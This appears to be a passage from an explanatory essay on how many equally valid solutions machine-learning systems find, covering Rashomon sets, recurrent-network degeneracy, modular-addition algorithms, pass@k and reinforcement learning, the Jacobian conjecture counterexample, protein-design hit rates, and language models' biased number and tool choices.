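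Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in initial weights, only in data order or only in dropout, and other pools in which all three varied. On three data sets of numerical features, changing the initial weights usually left the fewest networks within the tolerance, but those networks disagreed the most. The number of near-equal solutions in a pool is therefore not a reliable measure of how different they are.

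When all three sources of randomness varied, the results were close to those from varying the initial weights alone. This fits Barak and colleagues' finding that the time a network takes to learn a parity depends mostly on its initial weights. But every network in the data-order and dropout pools started from the same initial weights, so the results from those pools may partly reflect that one starting point. On two sets of images, it mattered much less which source varied.

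Ambiguity reached about 50 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, even though the networks had similar error rates of about 14 percent. If 100 such networks made errors independently, at least one would disagree on almost every photograph, so an ambiguity of 50 percent means that their errors overlapped heavily.

Rudin argues that noisy outcomes produce large Rashomon sets, and that the effect may be weaker in problems such as image recognition, where the input determines the answer. Disagreement between models also means something different when outcomes are noisy. If two networks label a photograph of a cat differently, at least one is wrong. But whether a prisoner reoffends may depend on events after release, so the recorded features may not contain the answer.

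### How varied recurrent networks are

A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step, carrying its internal activity from each step to the next. Neuroscientists train these networks on memory and decision tasks and study them as possible models of the brain, so it matters whether another run would have produced a different mechanism. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical settings can find qualitatively different solutions, which fall into a handful of classes. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also finds several internal structures for one task, though some features recur in most runs, and a researcher can't identify those features by examining only one network.

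Huang and Rajan of Harvard's Kempner Institute measured this variety, known as degeneracy, in 3,400 networks (*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2026). They trained 50 networks on each of four tasks and repeated the experiment under different conditions. They compared the networks' weights after allowing for reordered neurons, and their internal activity by how it changed over time. To compare behaviour on new data, they tested each network on sequences twice as long as those in training.

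| Change | Weights | Internal activity | Behaviour on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More varied | More alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More varied | More alike | More varied |
| Wider network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Making a task harder, such as by adding things to remember, seems to leave fewer workable mechanisms, but the weights that implement them end up farther apart. Huang and Rajan suggest this happens because harder tasks involve more directions in weight space. Someone who compared only the weights would therefore conclude that harder tasks have more varied solutions, the opposite of what they would conclude from the activity alone.

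Feature learning means that a network reshapes its internal representations during training instead of relying on the random ones it started with. Strengthening feature learning made the networks' activity more alike on the training task but their behaviour on longer sequences more varied. Similar mechanisms on familiar data therefore don't guarantee similar behaviour on other data. Widening a network normally weakens feature learning, so the experiment on wider networks held feature learning constant.

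### Clocks and pizzas

The best-known dispute about internal methods concerns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to do this addition with numbers that wrap around at 59. They described two algorithms, both of which represent the numbers as points on a circle and reached perfect accuracy.

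The clock algorithm adds angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. They add up to 390 degrees, which is the same as 30, the position of 1. The pizza algorithm instead finds the midpoint of the straight line between the two points. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies in the direction of 15 degrees, and doubling that angle also gives 30 degrees.

The pizza algorithm has a weakness when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. Zhong and colleagues give the scores that the algorithms assign to a possible answer *c* for the inputs *a* and *b*:

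clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

Here *w* = 2π*k*/59, where the whole number *k*, called the frequency, sets the order of the numbers around the circle. The extra factor in the pizza formula shrinks as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8 percent of the sums right, compared with 91.4 percent with three circles.

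The extra factor also distinguishes the algorithms, because the correct answer's score depends on the difference between the inputs only in the pizza formula. Zhong and colleagues used this test to see which algorithm networks learned as they varied the strength of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions. Networks learned the pizza algorithm when attention was weak and the clock algorithm when it was strong, with a sharp transition that came at a higher strength in wider networks. Either algorithm could give perfect accuracy, so the architecture acted as an unstated criterion for choosing between them. Only 34 percent of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy passed the test for circular representations. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

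McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that these methods are more alike than they seem and share a scheme based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, a whole number from 0 to 90 is fixed by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For example, only 10 leaves remainders of 3 and 10, respectively. Each frequency in the networks similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and combining a few frequencies singles out one. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers.

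Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the clock and the pizza network, the inputs to a group of neurons with the same frequency formed the flat disc that the pizza algorithm predicts, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99 percent of the variation. The team found a different shape, a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), in networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of adding their representations.

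Whether the clock and pizza networks use one method or two depends partly on the level of description. They share a general scheme and a similar early representation, but they differ on Zhong and colleagues' measures. One measure runs from 0 to 1, and a low value means that the correct answer's score depends heavily on the difference between the inputs. The example pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. Anyone who claims that retraining always finds the same method should therefore state which differences they are ignoring.

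The frequencies are a clearer case of arbitrary selection. The modulus 59 has 29 distinct frequencies, which gives 3,654 possible sets of three. Because 59 is prime, relabelling the numbers can turn any frequency into any other without changing the rules of addition, so nothing about the task favours one over another. McCracken and colleagues found that with the modulus 66, which is not prime, networks favoured frequencies that share a factor with 66. Retraining can reveal this kind of bias because it shows how often each option comes up.

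### What agreement across runs shows

If every run gives the same solution, it may be the only one, or the training method may favour it over others that would work. Qian and Pehlevan (2025) found a case of the second kind in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*. They trained 40 networks, using ten seeds at each of four scales of initial weights, to keep a running total of whichever of two noisy signals a cue indicated. All 40 learned the same solution, in which the network's activity moves along a line of nearly stable states and its position on the line records the total.

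Qian and Pehlevan then trained another network with an added penalty if its activity could be used to predict that of the first. The penalty excluded the part of the activity that drives the output, since any two networks that solve the task must be similar there. The new network also learned the task, but its activity oscillated, and it didn't use the line of stable states to store the total. On some tasks, alternatives found this way did better than the standard networks under difficult or unfamiliar conditions. The 40 standard networks had agreed because they shared a bias towards simple solutions, even though others existed.

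More seeds probably would not have revealed this. Forty matching runs can rule out common alternatives, but they would still miss a solution that training produces 7 percent of the time in about one of every 20 such experiments. No number of runs will reveal an alternative that training never produces.

Changing the architecture or training method is a stronger test, because it can change the bias as well as the random draws. By varying the strength of attention, Zhong and colleagues found differences that reruns at one setting could have missed. The shared scheme that McCracken and colleagues found is more convincing because it appeared in several architectures, though those networks still had much in common, including training by gradient descent. Qian and Pehlevan looked for alternatives directly by penalising similarity. This method can prove that a solution isn't unique, but the question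 stays open if the search finds nothing. Rudin notes that for some simple types of model, such as small decision trees, researchers can now list every good model, which settles the question.

### Resolving disagreement and what it costs

One way to handle predictive multiplicity is to use several models and act only when they agree. Lockfisch and colleagues tested groups of two, five and ten networks that made a prediction only if it was unanimous and otherwise left the case to a doctor. This generally made the predictions more accurate and more consistent between groups, but it left more cases for doctors and required training more networks. It also did not prevent errors that all the networks shared.

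In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) decide which cases need human review by combining how decisive the models' average prediction is with how much each model's prediction changes when the input changes slightly. Reviewing more cases catches more errors but takes more expert time. Using a group of models reduces arbitrariness but may not remove it, because two small groups can still disagree with each other.

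Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, edit the predictions instead. One of their methods finds pairs of models that disagree, uses separate labelled data to check which is less accurate on those cases, and moves that model's predictions towards the correct labels and the average of all the models. This often brought disagreement close to zero while keeping accuracy competitive, though some of the reduction follows directly from pulling predictions towards a common average. The method also needs extra labelled data and can't correct a bias that all the models share. Partly for that reason, Haghighat and colleagues added two other methods, one that corrects a model's bias on similar cases and one that corrects suspicious labels.

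Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 systems produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. This explicit rule would replace an arbitrary choice between systems. On the 2019 releases, it wrongly flagged 27.8 percent of people who didn't reoffend, compared with an average of 43.0 percent for single scoring systems built without the search for smaller group differences. But it missed 31.1 percent of those who did reoffend, up from 17.0 percent. The average of its accuracy on the two groups rose only from 70.0 to 70.6 percent, so the policy mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other.

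## Success rates and single discoveries on hard problems

A system with a low success rate can still make a discovery if its attempts can be checked quickly, because it can make many attempts and keep the one that works. A mathematical counterexample or a computer program can often be checked immediately, whereas a prediction that a prisoner will reoffend can't be checked until long after the prison has acted on it.

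### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, all of *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a model has a probability *p* = 0.001 of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once reaches one half after about 693 attempts and 95 percent after about 3,000. Pass@*k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, so pass@1 is its ordinary success rate.

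The probability *p* is the success rate *q*(*A*), not the solution density μ(*A*). It measures how easily one system finds a solution with a given prompt and settings. For the program that factors 8,051 by trying each divisor in turn, *p* is 1, however rare the factors are among whole numbers. The success rate equals the solution density when a system draws its answers at random from the reference distribution, as in blind search with repetition.

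A model's average success rate doesn't determine how many problems it will solve with repeated attempts. Suppose its pass@1 is 10 percent. If it has a 10 percent chance of solving every problem on each attempt, it will solve nearly all of them given 100 attempts at each. If it always solves one problem in ten and never solves the others, it will still solve only 10 percent.

### Does reinforcement learning add solutions?

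Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a language model new solutions or makes solutions it could already produce more likely. In RLVR, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

Pass@*k* is the main evidence on both sides. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 2 to 60 percent and lowers it on another from 0.5 percent to zero. The model's average pass@1 rises from 1.25 to 30 percent, but its average pass@1,000, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, falls from 99.7 to 50 percent.

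*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier evaluation in which standard RLVR often raised pass@1 but did not extend the range of problems the model could solve in many attempts, and sometimes narrowed it. A likely reason is that the model learns only from successful attempts. If the chance of success *p* is 0.001 per attempt, eight attempts have less than a 1 percent chance of earning any reward, so the model learns almost nothing from the problems that most need a new approach.

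The paper argues, as its title indicates, that a curriculum can take a model beyond this limit. A curriculum usually starts with easier problems, so the model earns some rewards from the beginning. Revealing one of the hidden bits in a parity problem helps in a similar way.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) argues that RLVR itself creates new abilities. It cites studies in which pass@*k* rose substantially after training, and proposes that a model can improve at small steps it already sometimes gets right, then combine them into solutions it did not previously produce. For example, if a solution needs 20 independent steps and the model gets each one right 30 percent of the time, it will succeed about once in 29 billion attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90 percent, it will succeed about once in eight attempts.

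In this example, training has only made existing steps more probable, yet it has produced a solution that nobody would have seen before, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A language model gives every possible next token some probability, so unless the software excludes unlikely tokens, every solution short enough to write has some chance of appearing. Whether a solution counts as new depends on how many attempts researchers allow. The curriculum paper therefore gives both models the same large number of attempts, and counts the limit as moved if previously unsolved problems become solvable.

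That comparison needs a strict checker. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and the checker tests only that number, 1,000 random guesses have a 63 percent chance of including the right answer. A high pass@*k* can then come from luck, which would make the original model look more capable than it is.

### The Jacobian counterexample

Some discoveries come with no success rate. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* describes the announcement as a very casual post on X.

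The conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller raised in 1939, concerns maps that turn *n* complex numbers into *n* others using polynomials. A map's Jacobian determinant is a quantity computed from its derivatives. Where it isn't zero, the map is locally invertible, meaning that inputs close to each other have different outputs. Keller's question was whether a map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere must have a polynomial inverse, in which case no two inputs could ever share an output. Alpöge's map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the three numbers

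(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*),

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*),

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*.

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. For the second input, the last formula gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also confirmed the result with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs.

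In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (2026) explained why such an easily checked map is "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". The Jacobian determinant of a degree-seven map in three variables can have degree 18, and every coefficient except the constant one must be zero. That gives 1,329 equations, while each of the three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients. The polynomials in Alpöge's map have degrees 7, 6 and 4, so a tighter count gives 679 equations for 239 coefficients in total.

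The simple invertible map (*x* + *y*⁷, *y*, *z*) satisfies all 1,329 equations, so the number of equations doesn't prove that solutions are rare. The search space is still enormous. Multiplied out, Alpöge's map has 16 nonzero coefficients, all whole numbers between −12 and 12. A program that drew all 239 coefficients at random from that range would have about a 1 in 10^334 chance of producing this exact map.

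Other counterexamples would also count as success, but they are rare. In *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture*, Pissolato (2026) proved that, for any limits on the degrees, all counterexamples lie outside a dense open set of maps, and a map with random coefficients drawn from a continuous range has probability 0 of being a counterexample.

However, maps that meet the conjecture's condition are also rare by this standard. In one variable, *ax*² + *bx* + *c* has the derivative 2*ax* + *b*, which is zero somewhere unless *a* is zero, so a random quadratic fails the condition. Pissolato's theorem therefore does not establish how common counterexamples are among the maps that meet the condition.

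### A family of counterexamples

Some other counterexamples are trivial variations of Alpöge's map. *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) notes that composing the map with suitable invertible maps, before or after, gives another counterexample. These variations resemble networks that differ only in the order of their neurons.

Others differ in substance. Gao (2026) recounts in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* that Gallagher published an infinite family one day after Alpöge's announcement. For every whole number *d* that is three or greater, the family contains a map in which a typical output comes from exactly *d* inputs. Invertible changes of variables can't alter that number, so they can't turn one of these maps into another. Gao, with help from Claude Fable 5, added examples in four and five dimensions that do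 not reduce to the three-dimensional ones. The two-dimensional case is still open.

There are thus infinitely many counterexamples, but random coefficients have no chance of producing one. Counterexamples are rare enough among all polynomial maps that "needle" is a fair description, though the word could misleadingly suggest that only one exists.

Counterexamples are also much less rare among the candidates left by a good construction. Tao begins his explanation by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. Any of the three factors of the cubic *z*(*z* − *w*)(*z* + *w*) can be the linear one, so multiplication sends three different pairs to the same product. Multiplication is still locally invertible if the linear and quadratic polynomials share no root and a further condition fixes their scale, because after a small change in the cubic's roots, we can still tell which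 root belongs to the linear factor.

The remaining task is to find a three-dimensional slice of these pairs that a polynomial change of variables can turn into ordinary three-dimensional space. Up to symmetry, Tao finds only three kinds of slice to consider, and one of them works, so someone who has reached this point needs at most three tries.

*An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) derives essentially the same map by hand. Van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, chose *x* + *x*²*y* + *x*³*z* as one of the three polynomials, made the simplest choice at each later step, and solved the remaining equations. The derivation needs only elementary mathematics, but it began with a colleague's observation that one of Alpöge's polynomials has *x* as a factor. A short derivation is easier to find once the result is known, and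 mathematicians had missed this one for 87 years.

### What one success shows about the success rate

A single counterexample proves that the conjecture is false and that Claude, with whatever help it had, could find one. Unless someone also reports the number of attempts, the only value of *p* it rules out is zero. If the first and only attempt succeeded, *p* is probably not tiny, since a system with *p* below 0.05 would succeed on its first attempt less than one time in 20. One success in 1,000 attempts would give a 95 percent confidence interval for *p* of about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180.

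Attempts at other problems matter too. If a laboratory tried 1,000 famous problems once each, with a 0.001 chance of solving each, it would have a 63 percent chance of solving at least one. Readers who heard only about the successes would badly overestimate the system's success rate on such problems.

Another discovery by Claude shows how much failed work can precede a success. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that a staff member asked an unreleased version to attempt the then-unproved Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Claude first tried 650 ideas, and none worked. In a second session, which lasted a day and a half, about 60 copies of the model worked together and raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent.

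The second session was far longer than the work on any single idea in the first, so reporting this as one success in 651 attempts would be wrong. The result was also not the one the staff member had requested. Widening the set of acceptable results after seeing the outcome makes success more likely, so a fair estimate of *p* requires deciding in advance what counts as a success.

Anthropic adds that a similarly encouraging prompt helped Claude disprove the Jacobian conjecture, but doesn't report the number of attempts. A forum user, SonOfLilit, later got Claude Fable to find the counterexample again, as described in *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*. One copy of the model saw the answer and wrote hints for a second copy that had not, and SonOfLilit had the hints revised based on how the second copy did. This shows that the model can reach the counterexample with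 hints, but the hints removed much of the search. Measuring the original success rate would require running a model with no knowledge of the counterexample many times from the original prompt and reporting every failure.

### A measured hit rate for protein designs

Laboratory results for protein designs do include the failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes small proteins that GPT-6.2 designed, meant to bind to five target proteins. The partner company Onava made and tested 322 of them, and 35, or 10.9 percent, showed signs of binding. If the designs were independent, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way.

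The average hides large differences between targets. The Taiwanese news report *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號* (羅, 2026) lists 18 hits for IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA. If the designs were split equally among the targets, the hit rates would range from 28 percent for IL-17A to 1.6 percent for TrkA. At those rates, testing 20 designs would almost guarantee a hit for IL-17A but give only a 27 percent chance of one for TrkA.

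These success rates measure the whole process, not just GPT-6.2. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, but a specialised model supplied the amino acid sequences, and other specialised models chose which candidates to test. Such filtering can raise the hit rate without improving the designs.

The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a hit rate of 19 percent, which is a conventional benchmark. *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compares this figure with GPT-6's. Hit rates depend on the targets, the filtering and the definition of binding, so only a trial with the same targets and tests could show which method is better.

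Neither figure shows how rare binding proteins are. There are about 10^78 possible sequences of 60 amino acids, and the hit rate among carefully designed candidates is almost no evidence of what share of all those sequences bind. Estimating that share would require testing random sequences in the same way as a control. If binders were very rare, the control group might contain none, and zero hits among 322 random sequences would show only that the share was probably below about 1 percent.

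Starting from a protein that already binds improves the odds, much as starting from a pretrained model does for RandOpt. When GPT-6.2 wrote new sequences for existing small binders of the target MDM2, 75 of 88 showed signs of binding. The hit rate also depends on what counts as a success. As 羅 notes, the tests did not establish whether the proteins are stable, bind only to their targets or have useful biological effects. Requiring all three would leave fewer acceptable proteins and probably lower the hit rate.

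### Counting all the solutions

For some problems, researchers can list every solution of a given kind. The computer scientist Donald Knuth did this after Claude Opus 4.6 solved a problem he had worked on for several weeks. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) describes the problem, which concerns a grid of *m* × *m* × *m* points that wraps around at the edges. Three arrows leave each point, one along each axis, and the task is to divide all the arrows into three loops that each visit every point once. Claude found a rule that works for every odd *m* above 1, and Knuth proved it correct.

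Knuth then counted exactly 4,554 solutions to the 3 × 3 × 3 grid, of which 760, or about one in six, extend to every odd *m* by rules of the same type as Claude's. There are 6^27 ways, or about 10^21, to assign the arrows at the grid's 27 points to the three loops, so fewer than one assignment in 10^16 solves even this small grid. Claude had therefore found something rare among assignments, but its rule was one of 760 that would have met the request.

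Enumeration doesn't measure Claude's success rate. Claude found the working rule in its 31st exploration, about an hour into the session, but *p* isn't 1 in 31, because the explorations built on one another. In the 30th, Claude went back to a solution from the 20th and noticed the pattern that led to the rule. Fresh sessions would show how often Claude succeeds and whether it tends to reach the same few of the 760.

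The 760 rules are all valid, but some are simpler than others. Knuth looked at several and found none nicer than Claude's. Maximilian Reitbauer, working with GPT 5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, then found a rule that Knuth considers probably the simplest possible to compute. It was number 369 on Knuth's list.

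## Experiments in which every answer is valid

Someone choosing among Knuth's 760 rules could have a reason to prefer one, such as its simplicity. There is almost no such reason to prefer one answer to a request like "Give me a number between 1 and 30". All thirty whole numbers satisfy it equally well, so correctness can't explain why a language model answers 17. Researchers can also calculate the model's probability of giving each answer, because there are only thirty and each has one or two digits.

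In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) used this request to study three Qwen3 language models. They let each model write its usual opening words, held those words fixed, and calculated the probability that each number from 1 to 30 would come next. They then rescaled the thirty probabilities to add up to 1. The number 17 had a share of 0.79 in Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion weights, and 0.82 in a related version of that model. In the larger Qwen3-8B, 15 had a share of 0.53 and 17 had 0.47.

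These shares are scores over a list of candidates after a fixed opening, not frequencies of replies. A reply that spelled out "seventeen" would not count, and in ordinary use the opening words can vary between replies.

### The effective number of answers

The effective number of answers turns such shares into a single figure. If the model gives answer *n* with probability *p*ₙ, it is

1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*₃₀²).

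Two independent draws both give *n* with probability *p*ₙ², so the sum over all *n* is the probability that the two draws match. If all thirty numbers are equally likely, the sum is 30 × (1/30)² = 1/30, and the effective number is 30. If only two numbers ever come up, each half the time, the effective number is 2.

For Qwen3-4B, 17 contributes 0.79² = 0.624 to the sum. The other 0.21 of the probability adds least if it is spread evenly over the remaining 29 numbers (0.002) and most if it all falls on one of them (0.044). The sum is therefore between 0.626 and 0.668, so the effective number is between 1.5 and 1.6.

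| Distribution over 1 to 30 | Main shares | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/30 for every number | 30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 for 17 | 1.5 to 1.6 |
| Related 4B version | 0.82 for 17 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.53 for 15, 0.47 for 17 | 2.0 |

Two draws from Qwen3-4B's distribution would match about two-thirds of the time, even though thirty answers are equally good. As with Qian and Pehlevan's 40 matching networks, agreement between runs doesn't show that an answer is uniquely good. A system that always gives the same answer has an effective number of 1, whether that answer is the only correct one or one of thirty.

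Software can also make answers agree by always choosing the most likely token instead of drawing one at random. Qwen3-8B would then give the same number every time, even though 15 and 17 are almost equally likely.

The favourite also depends on the wording and formatting of the prompt. Huang and Liu gave Qwen3-4B twelve new versions of the request and took the most likely token at each step. It answered 15 five times and 5, 17, 23 and 25 once each, and it reached the length limit three times without choosing. On six questions with the fixed opening "The number is", adding an empty block where the model's reasoning normally goes raised the average share of 17 from 0.284 to 0.854. Repeating one prompt, like retraining a network at one setting, can therefore make a choice look more settled than it is.

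### What instruction tuning does to number choice

A base model has been through pretraining only. Instruction tuning trains it further to respond to requests as a chat assistant. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, measured how instruction tuning changes number choice in 15 pairs of base and tuned open-weight models, each with at most 8 billion weights. The prompt asked for a random integer from 1 to an upper limit of 5, 10, 20, 30 or 100.

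Ansari calculated the probabilities directly instead of collecting replies. The probability of each number is the product of the probabilities of the tokens that spell it and the probability that the model stops there. Without that last factor, the probability of 1 would include the probability of replies that continue to 17.

The study measures how far a choice is from uniform by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each number's probability and 1/*N*, where *N* is the top of the range. This equals the share of probability that would have to move to make all the numbers equally likely. For thirty numbers, it ranges from 0 to 0.967.

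In all 15 pairs, the tuned model was further from uniform than the base model on the range from 1 to 30. The distance increased least in SmolLM2-1.7B, from 0.145 to 0.260, and most in Google's Gemma 3 4B, from 0.135 to 0.966, which is almost the maximum. Before tuning, none of Gemma's answers had more than about 6 percent of the probability, so its effective number of answers was at least 16. After tuning, the number 17 had 99.96 percent of the probability, and the effective number of answers was 1.0.

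The two kinds of model needed different prompts, which makes them harder to compare. Base models continued a pattern of two worked examples, while tuned models received a chat request with "Answer" already written at the start of the reply. Sampling settings can't explain the concentration, because Ansari found it in the models' own probabilities. Cutting off unlikely tokens, as chat software often does, typically moved the distribution only another 0.035 away from uniform.

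Tuning pushed different models towards different numbers. The probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five. In Qwen3-1.7B it fell from 17.8 percent to 0.04 percent, while the probability of 15 rose to 99.3 percent.

Tuned models were more alike in the numbers they avoided. Base models typically gave the lowest and highest numbers 30 to 60 percent as often as an average number in between, while tuned models almost never gave them. On the range from 1 to 100, the multiples of ten from 10 to 90 made up about 92 percent of their fair share of base models' answers and almost none of tuned models' answers. Tuned models consistently preferred odd numbers only on this range, the largest, where 27 of 33 tests showed the preference.

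The unstated criterion of avoiding endpoints and round numbers still leaves 26 of the numbers from 1 to 30, and the most probable of them varies between models and wordings. Qwen3-8B assigned 17 a probability of 96 percent in Ansari's test and 47 percent in Huang and Liu's.

People have similar habits. Ansari cites a study by the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka, who asked 558 passers-by for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind. Across this and three earlier studies, 28.4 percent of 1,770 people chose 7. Kubovy and Psotka suggested that people look for an answer that seems spontaneous, which rules out the endpoints. Tuned models also usually favour 7 when choosing from 1 to 10. They may have learned such preferences from human writing in their training data, but Ansari could not test this because the companies have not published the data used for tuning.

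The word "random" in Ansari's prompt complicates the claim that every answer is valid. Any single number in the range is a valid reply, but a system that gives 17 in 99.96 percent of its replies isn't choosing at random in the usual sense. This failure is visible only in the distribution of replies. Ansari advises anyone who needs a random number to generate it with other software and pass it to the model.

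### Changing the answer by editing one neuron

Huang and Liu also looked for neurons that influence the choice. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, and adds a fixed pattern, multiplied by that number, to the signal that later layers receive. Researchers can silence a neuron by setting its activation to zero, without changing any weights.

Huang and Liu looked for candidate neurons in the last quarter of Qwen3-4B's layers. They compared prompts for the range 1 to 30 with prompts for other ranges, and ranked the neurons by how strongly their change in activation should affect the answer. They then silenced the top 20 one at a time. Of the neurons whose silencing left the usual answers for three other ranges unchanged, they kept the one that most increased the share of answers that were 17 for the range 1 to 40.

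Qwen3-4B rarely answers 17 on that range. Huang and Liu tested the neuron on 16 new wordings, with 32 replies to each, and silencing it raised the share of replies that were 17 from 2 to 77 percent. Silencing single neurons in the other two models raised the share from 0 to 69 percent and from 15 to 95 percent. For comparison, Huang and Liu silenced 100 random neurons whose patterns were about as large. None of them raised the share by more than 0.3 percentage points, although some may have had little effect because they were already less active.

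Silencing the neuron in Qwen3-4B makes 17 more common, so the neuron can't simply be where the model stores a preference for 17. Its activity seems to make numbers that start with 2 or 3 more likely. Without that activity, 1 becomes the most likely first digit, and the rest of the network then makes 7 the most likely second digit. In two prompts that Huang and Liu examined closely, silencing the neuron changed the reply from 23 to 17.

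A smaller edit to the same neuron changed the network's answer from 17 to 15 when the range was 1 to 30. Just before the answer, Huang and Liu raised the activation from about −9.9 to −8.0. The share of 17 fell from 0.596 to 0.492, and the share of 15 rose from 0.404 to 0.507. Both answers start with 1, and the edit had ended before the network processed that digit. Its effect persisted in the internal values that the network stores at each position and reuses to produce later tokens. When Huang and Liu restored the unedited values in two later layers, the answer went back to 17.

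They chose this prompt because the edit changed its answer. It was the only one of 18 prompts in which any measured edit changed the most likely number. Before the edit, 17 was only about 1.5 times as likely as 15, while in a typical prompt the more likely of the two was hundreds of millions of times as likely as the other. With another wording, a slightly stronger edit also shifted probability from 17 towards 15, but the answer stayed 17. The neuron has a fairly consistent influence, but it can switch the answer from 17 to 15 only when the two are nearly tied.

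These experiments identify a point where someone can influence the choice, but they don't show where the preference originates. A network's answer depends on a long chain of calculations, and an edit at any of many points along the chain could change it. If forcing a neuron to an unusual value changes the answer, that doesn't establish that the neuron normally decides it.

Huang and Liu tested this with values that the neuron takes on its own. Asking for a number with every option equally likely changes the model's probabilities considerably. If the neuron were responsible, copying its activation from one version of the request to the other should reproduce much of that change. On a scale where 0 means no movement and 1 means a complete match, copying the activation moved the probabilities by an average of at most 0.017 in the three models. In a separate test with requests for a random number,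 copying the whole signal at one layer moved them by 0.42 in Qwen3-4B and 0.35 in Qwen3-8B, while copying the neuron alone moved them slightly the wrong way.

The neuron therefore accounts for little of the normal variation in the answer, even though editing it can have a large effect. Huang and Liu do not establish where the preference for 17 comes from. Finding out would probably require changing what the model is trained on and checking whether the preference changes too.

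### Choosing between equivalent tools

*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models choose between tools that do the same job. Models can call on outside software, such as a weather service or a translator, and several companies often offer equivalent tools, so any of them is a valid choice. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B extra training on about 3.5 million tokens of text filled with the description of one language-identification tool. The model's use of that tool rose from 0.6 percent to 12.8 percent of its choices among five. Exposure in training can therefore strengthen a preference, but here the tool's share stayed below the 20 percent that an equal split would give it.

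The main experiment used ten groups of five tools, and each group had 100 requests that any of its five tools could handle. It tested seven models released between 2023 and 2025. Each model received every request five times, with the tool list rotated so that each tool came first once.

Rotating the list separates a preference for a tool from a preference for a position. A model that always takes the first tool will use all five equally often, so its choices have a total variation distance from uniform of 0 for tools and 0.8, the maximum, for positions. For a model that always takes the same tool, the distances are 0.8 for tools and 0 for positions. If the order never changed and the favoured tool were first, the two models would make the same choices and nobody could tell them apart.

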